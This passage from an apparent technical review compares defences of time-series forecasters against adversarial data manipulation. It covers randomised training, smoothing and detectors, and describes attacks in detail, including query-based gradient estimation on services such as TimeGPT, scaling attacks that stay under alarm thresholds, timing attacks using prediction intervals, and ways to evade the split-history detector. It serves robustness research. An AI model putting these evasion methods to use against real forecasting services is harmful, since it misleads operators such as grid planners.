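| Forecast length | Series altered | No defence | Randomised training | Randomised training and smoothing | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
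| 24 hours | 0 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| 24 hours | 5 | 0.339 | 0.262 | 0.255 | 0.457 |
| 24 hours | 9 | 1.314 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 2.182 |
| 168 hours | 0 | 0.359 | 0.377 | 0.343 | 0.394 |
| 168 hours | 5 | 0.606 | 0.598 | 0.552 | 0.636 |
| 168 hours | 9 | 1.214 | 1.294 | 1.234 | 1.178 |

The ranking is almost the reverse of the one for DeepVAR. At 24 hours, smoothing had the lowest error however many series the attacker altered, while the learned-attacker defence made the forecaster 66% worse than no defence when the attacker altered nine. At 168 hours, smoothing had the lowest error when the attacker altered fewer than nine series.

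Most of the gain at 24 hours came from randomised training, and smoothing lowered the error by only a further 2% to 5%. Smoothing helped more at 168 hours, where it lowered the error by 5% to 9% compared with randomised training alone. These gains are small but more consistent than those on DeepVAR.

Liu and colleagues don't explain why their adversarial training failed on Informer. They kept the settings from the DeepVAR traffic tests, which may not have suited a different network. Informer also makes point forecasts, so it can't respond to a mock attack by widening its distribution, which may have helped DeepVAR. The failure therefore isn't good evidence that adversarial training in general is worse than adding noise.

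### Adversarial training in other forecasters

Other teams have made forecasters more robust without randomness at prediction time. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) attacked recurrent networks that predicted household electricity use and the remaining life of hard disks. They trained the networks on perturbed data and also hardened the weights layer by layer. They report that these defences reduced root mean squared error by 72% on electricity and 95% on hard disks.

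In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) forecast traffic on mobile-phone networks. Their defence uses one neural network to detect altered histories and another to remove the changes before an ordinary forecaster makes its prediction. Compared with existing methods based on adversarial training, its mean squared error was up to 2.7 times lower on clean data and 2.5 times lower on altered data. They generated the training perturbations on an undefended forecaster, because attacking a model as it becomes more robust could give weaker perturbations. A stricter test would attack the detector, the cleaning network and the forecaster together.

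Neither team compared its method with smoothing. Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing, but not adversarial training, on vehicle paths. In one of their simulator tests, adding noise to the control inputs more than halved ADAPT's error under the largest attack, from 2.95 metres to 1.43, without retraining. The error without an attack stayed at about 1.17 metres. Noise at prediction time can therefore help some forecasters considerably, at least against the attack tested, but nobody knows whether adversarial training would have done as well.

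### Combining random weights with adversarial training

In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) combine adversarial training with random choice. They copy a trained transformer several times, add random noise to each copy's weights, and train every copy on perturbed inputs. For each forecast, the system picks some copies at random and averages their predictions. One version adds noise to all the weights, while the other picks one part of the network for each copy, such as the attention layers, and adds noise only there.

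The main result comes from household appliance data, where the attacker could change each input by up to half of its full range. An iterated attack raised the undefended model's root mean squared error to 3.86, while the error of both random pools stayed at 0.079. But every copy in the pools had been adversarially trained, unlike the undefended model. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't test an adversarially trained model on its own, so the random choice may have contributed nothing.

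The pool errors also changed suspiciously little. When the attacker's limit rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the error of the pool with noise in one part rose only from 0.0781 to 0.0786. This could mean that the copies were very robust, or that their forecasts didn't depend on most of their input. Errors on unattacked inputs would help to show which, but the results tables don't include them.

On weather data from Jena, Germany, the same kind of pool did worse than the undefended model under a one-step attack. At a limit of 0.5, its error was 0.303, compared with 0.159 for the undefended model and 0.072 for the pool with noise in all the weights. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the pools did better in all conditions. Training a pool also took 6 to 91 times as long as training the undefended model.

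Bhardwaj and colleagues give the formula for an attack that averages over the pool but leave adaptive attacks to future work. Their experiments combine randomness with adversarial training and do not include a version without randomness. Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training alone but did not smooth the resulting forecaster. Measuring what randomness adds would require adversarially training one forecaster, running it with and without noise at prediction time, and attacking each version adaptively at the same budget.

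## Does randomness help when the attacker cannot see inside the model?

Some companies sell forecasts through an online service and keep the network's weights private. An attacker then can't compute gradients directly, but can send the service altered histories and compare the forecasts it returns. If those forecasts are randomised, the attacker needs more queries to see the effect of each alteration. The number of extra queries depends on what the service returns, and some attacks don't need its forecasts at all.

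### Estimating a slope from two queries

To find out how strongly a forecast depends on one reading, the attacker sends the original history and a copy in which that reading is higher by a small step $h$. The estimated slope is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar Y(x+h) - \bar Y(x)}{h}$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average of the $n$ forecasts that the service returns for each history.

The forecaster in the earlier example predicts a mean of $0.8x$ with a standard deviation of 2. If the attacker raises $x$ by 0.5, the mean forecast rises by 0.4. With a point forecaster, the attacker could measure this rise in two queries. With one random draw per history, the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of about 2.8, seven times the rise. If the attacker averages $n$ draws per history, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8/n}$, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 800 draws for each history. The estimated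 slope still has a standard error of 0.2, a quarter of the true slope.

The attacker needs far fewer draws with a larger step. A step of 5 raises the mean forecast by 4, so eight draws per history give the same relative accuracy. The attack budget doesn't limit the step, because it applies to the false record the attacker finally plants, not to the test queries. But if the network is nonlinear, its average slope over a long step may differ from its slope at the true history.

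A real forecasting model draws on many readings. If it gives each of 168 readings a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, the attacker must change one reading by 8 units to move the forecast by 0.4. The attacker can reuse the original history's draws in all 168 comparisons, so estimating the whole gradient takes 169 × 800 = 135,200 draws. A gradient-sign attack can work with fewer. With 50 draws per history, one-sixteenth as many, the attacker gets about 84% of the signs right and achieves about 68% of the full shift.

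Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, paid $99 a month for 10,000 queries to TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting model. At that rate, with one random draw per query, estimating the full gradient would cost about $1,340 and take more than 13 months on one subscription. The rougher version needs 8,450 draws, which fits within one month's quota.

### When the service averages its own forecasts

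If the service returns the mean of 200 sample paths, four answers per history are as good as 800 draws, and estimating the full gradient takes 676 queries, which cost less than $7. A median is a little noisier than a mean, so the attacker would need six or seven answers per history. A service that returns the mean the network computes adds no noise.

Reusing a random seed also removes the protection. Programmers often fix the seed so that the same query always gives the same answer. In the example, each draw is $0.8x + 2\xi$. If two queries use the same noise $\xi$, subtracting one answer from the other cancels it, so a single pair of answers gives exactly 0.4.

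The attacker and the honest user both want the mean forecast, so noise that obscures it for the attacker also obscures it for the user. Limiting the number of queries would slow the attacker without making each forecast less accurate.

### Attacks on language-model forecasters

Language models can forecast a series without any training on it. One method, LLMTime, writes the readings as a string of digits and has the model continue it. TimeLLM converts the series into a form that an existing language model can process, while TimeGPT learned from time series alone. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked all three without using the models' gradients. They ran LLMTime with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa and Mistral, all since superseded. Across several datasets, their perturbations reduced accuracy much more than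 random noise did.

Ma and colleagues repeated this attack on TimeGPT, TimeLLM and Google's TimesFM. They used data on the oil temperature of electricity transformers in China and on electricity consumption in northern Illinois and Romania. The table gives the mean absolute error before and after the attack.

| Dataset | TimeGPT | TimeLLM | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 0.269 → 0.345 | 0.257 → 0.368 | 0.245 → 0.324 |
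| Northern Illinois | 0.282 → 0.448 | 0.480 → 0.555 | 0.257 → 0.425 |
| Romania | 0.154 → 0.423 | 0.403 → 0.534 | 0.208 → 0.397 |

The increases range from 16% to 175%. Ma and colleagues don't report how many queries the attack needed, or whether the services returned single draws or pooled forecasts. They also didn't vary the amount of randomness. Their results show that attackers can mislead these forecasters without seeing inside them, but not whether noisier forecasts would have made the attack harder.

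The attack seemed to do less damage when the attacker could not see inside the model. On the Illinois data, projected gradient descent with full access to TimesFM raised the error to 0.665. The query-based attack added only about 40% as much error. The comparison is loose because the full-access attack aimed to push the forecast to zero, and the query-based attack may have had a different target.

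### Attacks that make no queries

Noise in the forecasts can't hinder an attacker who prepares a fixed list of changes in advance, without querying the model. These changes move the mean forecast by the same amount however widely the individual draws scatter. Randomness can reduce the damage only if it makes the mean forecast less sensitive to the changes, as smoothing sometimes does.

One attack of this kind needs no substitute network. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, studied Spacetime, a forecaster that summarises the history in an internal state and updates it with mostly linear equations. It has no randomness. Their attacker must avoid setting off an alarm, instead of staying within a norm budget. In one version, the alarm sounds when the distance between the forecast $\hat y$ and the actual values $y$ exceeds a threshold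 $\delta$. An attack that takes this distance right up to the threshold satisfies

$$\|\hat y\|^2 - 2\beta\,\|\hat y\|\,\|y\| + \|y\|^2 = \delta^2$$

where $\beta$ is the cosine of the angle between forecast and actual values, and is close to 1 for an accurate forecaster. The attacker solves this for the length of $\hat y$ and assumes that the forecast grows in proportion to the history. The attack then consists of multiplying every past reading by the same factor. If $\beta$ is 1, that factor is $1 \pm \delta/\|y\|$. (The published version stays slightly below the threshold.)

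In the electricity test, the threshold was 400 and each forecast covered 12 hours. If demand were steady at 700 kilowatts, $\|y\|$ would be about 2,425, so the attacker could raise the whole history by about 16%. Every hourly forecast would then rise by about 115 kilowatts without triggering an alarm. Sampling the network's weights would probably not help, because every sampled network would also forecast higher demand.

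A random forecaster could even let this attacker shift the forecast further without being noticed. The operator has to set the threshold high enough to avoid false alarms from ordinary forecast errors, and random draws add to those errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 60 kilowatts and the draws add independent noise of 45, the combined standard deviation is 75. The threshold must then rise by about 25%, and the largest shift the attacker can cause unnoticed rises with it. Pooling many draws would avoid most of this increase.

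The attack needs the actual future values, so an attacker working live would have to estimate them, perhaps from the previous day's demand. The next table gives the mean absolute error on three other datasets.

| Dataset | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Attack without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

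Anand and Pappas conclude that attacks without access to the model can cause at least 33% more error than projected gradient descent with a small step. In this table, the difference is between 40% and 277%. But the gradient attack was very weak. It barely changed the error on births, and the error on river flow was lower with the attack than without it. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks that beat white-box ones as a sign of a faulty test, and the small step is a likely cause here. On electricity data, the attack without model access performed about as well as gradient attacks with small and moderate steps. The experiments show that a crude attack can do serious damage, but they do not show that access to the model gives an attacker no advantage.

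They also report that adversarial training can reduce the error under attack by up to 10%. That figure compares two kinds of adversarial training, one limited by an alarm and the other by the size of the changes. When the same forecaster is compared before and after training, the error under attack fell by 5% on traffic, 16% on river flow and 3% on births. On river flow, the error without an attack fell even further, from 10.62 to 7.35. The attack added 1.4 to the error before training and 2.8 afterwards, so training made the forecaster more accurate there but not more robust.

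### One change per reading

The more common attack without queries is a transferred one, prepared on a substitute network. Su and colleagues tested this under their rule that overlapping windows must share the same changes. If reading $t$ is the $l$-th value in window $n$, the rule requires

$$\delta_{n,l} = p_t, \qquad t = n + l - 1, \qquad |p_t| \le 0.1\,|v_t|$$

where $v_t$ is the true reading and $p_t$ the single change made to it. They used windows of 96 readings. An attacker who treats 1,000 consecutive windows separately can choose 96,000 changes, but the rule leaves only 1,095.

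The attack adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading, then moves the reading in the direction that does the most harm overall. The table compares it with standard attacks, which compute each window's changes separately and then pick one of the conflicting values for a reading at random. The figures are average increases in mean squared error across four forecasters, none of which had a randomised defence.

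| Dataset | White-box, separate windows | White-box, shared gradients | Transfer, separate windows | Transfer, shared gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 4.6% | 10.9% | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| Electricity use | 5.4% | 25.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| Traffic | 1.9% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The separate-window attack here is projected gradient descent. Testing with it and then forcing its changes to agree across windows would make the forecasters look much safer than they are, because an attack designed to meet that requirement did at least twice as much damage in every column pair. Even so, when the attacker had to rely on transfer, changing readings by up to 10% raised the error on traffic by only 2%.

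A realistic test of a randomised forecaster would alter one series, slide the window along it, and draw new noise for each forecast. A false reading stays in the window for 96 forecasts in a row, so averaging over consecutive forecasts would remove much of the noise but keep any consistent effect of the false readings.

The attack by Su and colleagues still could not be run on a live feed, because it chooses a change for noon using gradients from windows that end hours later, along with the true values that follow those windows. It suits an attacker who edits a stored record before someone runs forecasts on it. A live version would have to choose each change from the data available at that moment, and would probably do less damage.

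### Using the forecast's uncertainty to time an attack

An attacker who can alter only a few readings can use a forecaster's prediction intervals to decide when to act. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead and gives an interval with each forecast. The attacker keeps a list of recent interval widths and attacks only when the current interval is among the widest, for example the top 10%. Computing the perturbation requires the network's weights, but the timing depends only on the widths.

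The attack selects moments when the forecaster is least certain, many of them during peaks in demand. The paper describes the forecaster as confident at these moments, but a wide interval normally indicates uncertainty, and the paper's own explanation is that the intervals widen in volatile periods.

With a small perturbation, an iterated attack that used the intervals to choose when to strike produced a root mean squared error of 0.280 at the attacked moments, compared with 0.129 for an attack that ignored the intervals. On a second collection of household data, the timed attack's error was up to 2.42 times that of the untimed attack. A separate detector was also less able to recognise the timed attacks.

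These ratios probably overstate the benefit of good timing. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report the errors at attacked moments but not the errors at the same moments without an attack. Demand is harder to predict when the interval is wide, so errors at those moments would have been higher even without an attack. With a perturbation three times as large, the advantage on the first dataset shrank to 0.310 against 0.287, as we would expect if part of the original gap came from the choice of moments.

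A service that publishes intervals or sample paths gives the same timing information to attackers who can't see its weights. Narrow intervals would also help them by showing when they need the fewest queries. If the forecast's standard deviation fell from 2 to 1, the attacker in the earlier example would need 200 draws per history instead of 800. But hiding the intervals would also take them away from users who need them for planning.

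### Comparing forecasts from parts of the history

Researchers who tried to detect attacks on Bayesian image classifiers looked for disagreement between randomly sampled networks. Ma and colleagues look for it between forecasts that one unchanged model makes from different parts of the same history. Their method relies on a forecaster, such as TimeGPT, that accepts histories of any length.

In one version, the detector splits 480 readings into 240 odd-numbered and 240 even-numbered readings and requests a forecast from each half. It computes the correlation between the two forecasts, which is high if they rise and fall together. Both halves of a genuine history contain the same trend, so the forecasts should agree. An attacker fits the perturbation to the full history, so it may affect the two halves differently. The detector raises an alarm if the correlation falls below a threshold, which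 Ma and colleagues set using only clean data so that about 1% of genuine histories would trigger the alarm.

The table gives the range of results across the three energy datasets. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of splitting the history for TimeGPT and TimesFM, but only one per dataset for TimeLLM.

| Forecaster | False alarms on clean histories | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–5.2% | 0–7.3% |
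| TimeLLM | 1.0–7.2% | 0.9–8.7% |
| TimesFM | 0–5.8% | 0–8.7% |

On the Illinois data, with the history split into three, the detector missed no more than 1% of white-box attacks on TimesFM. About 30% of the missed attacks that were examined had not made the forecast worse. Some test sets had only 66 clean histories, so one history could change the false-alarm rate by 1.5 percentage points. False alarms could still be a nuisance, since a rate of 4% means about one a day for an operator who forecasts every hour.

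Randomising the forecasts would make this kind of detection harder. If random noise adds 10% to the variance of each forecast, two forecasts with the same underlying pattern have a correlation of about 0.91. One of the thresholds for TimeGPT was 0.915, so a typical genuine history would fall below it. The user would have to average many forecasts for each half before comparing them.

Ma and colleagues say that an adaptive attacker couldn't predict how the detector would split the history. The detector still worked when they tested several splits and when they tested an attack that altered only 40% of the readings. But neither test included an attacker who tried to make the forecasts from the different parts agree. Such an attacker could add a penalty for disagreement, averaged over the possible splits, to the attack's objective.

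The choice of splits also gives less protection than it appears to. In one test, the detector made four forecasts, which gave six pairs to compare, and Ma and colleagues count 63 ways to choose among those pairs. An attacker who made all four forecasts agree would pass all 63 checks. Ma and colleagues also say the defender's random choice stays fixed once made, like a random seed, so an attacker who learned it could plan around it.

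The scaling attack on Spacetime might get past the detector without any such planning. Multiplying the whole history by 1.16 multiplies the odd and even readings by the same factor, so the forecasts from both halves should rise together. A common change of scale does not affect correlation. Nobody appears to have tried this attack on the detector.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes an attacker who can query the forecaster and knows how the defence works, but not its exact settings. Shi and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples of clean and attacked data, using many features of the history and the forecast. The best version had an F1 score between 0.92 and 0.99 against the attack by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (a score of 1 means the detector finds every attack without false alarms). However, the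 experiments used that attack and an existing generator of realistic anomalies, and Shi and colleagues don't describe adjusting either one to evade the detector.

TimeGPT's own anomaly detection, which flags readings that fall outside its prediction intervals, scored no more than 0.32 on any dataset. An interval wide enough for ordinary variation in demand will also contain many small false changes, so an attacker can often alter the history without pushing any single reading outside it.
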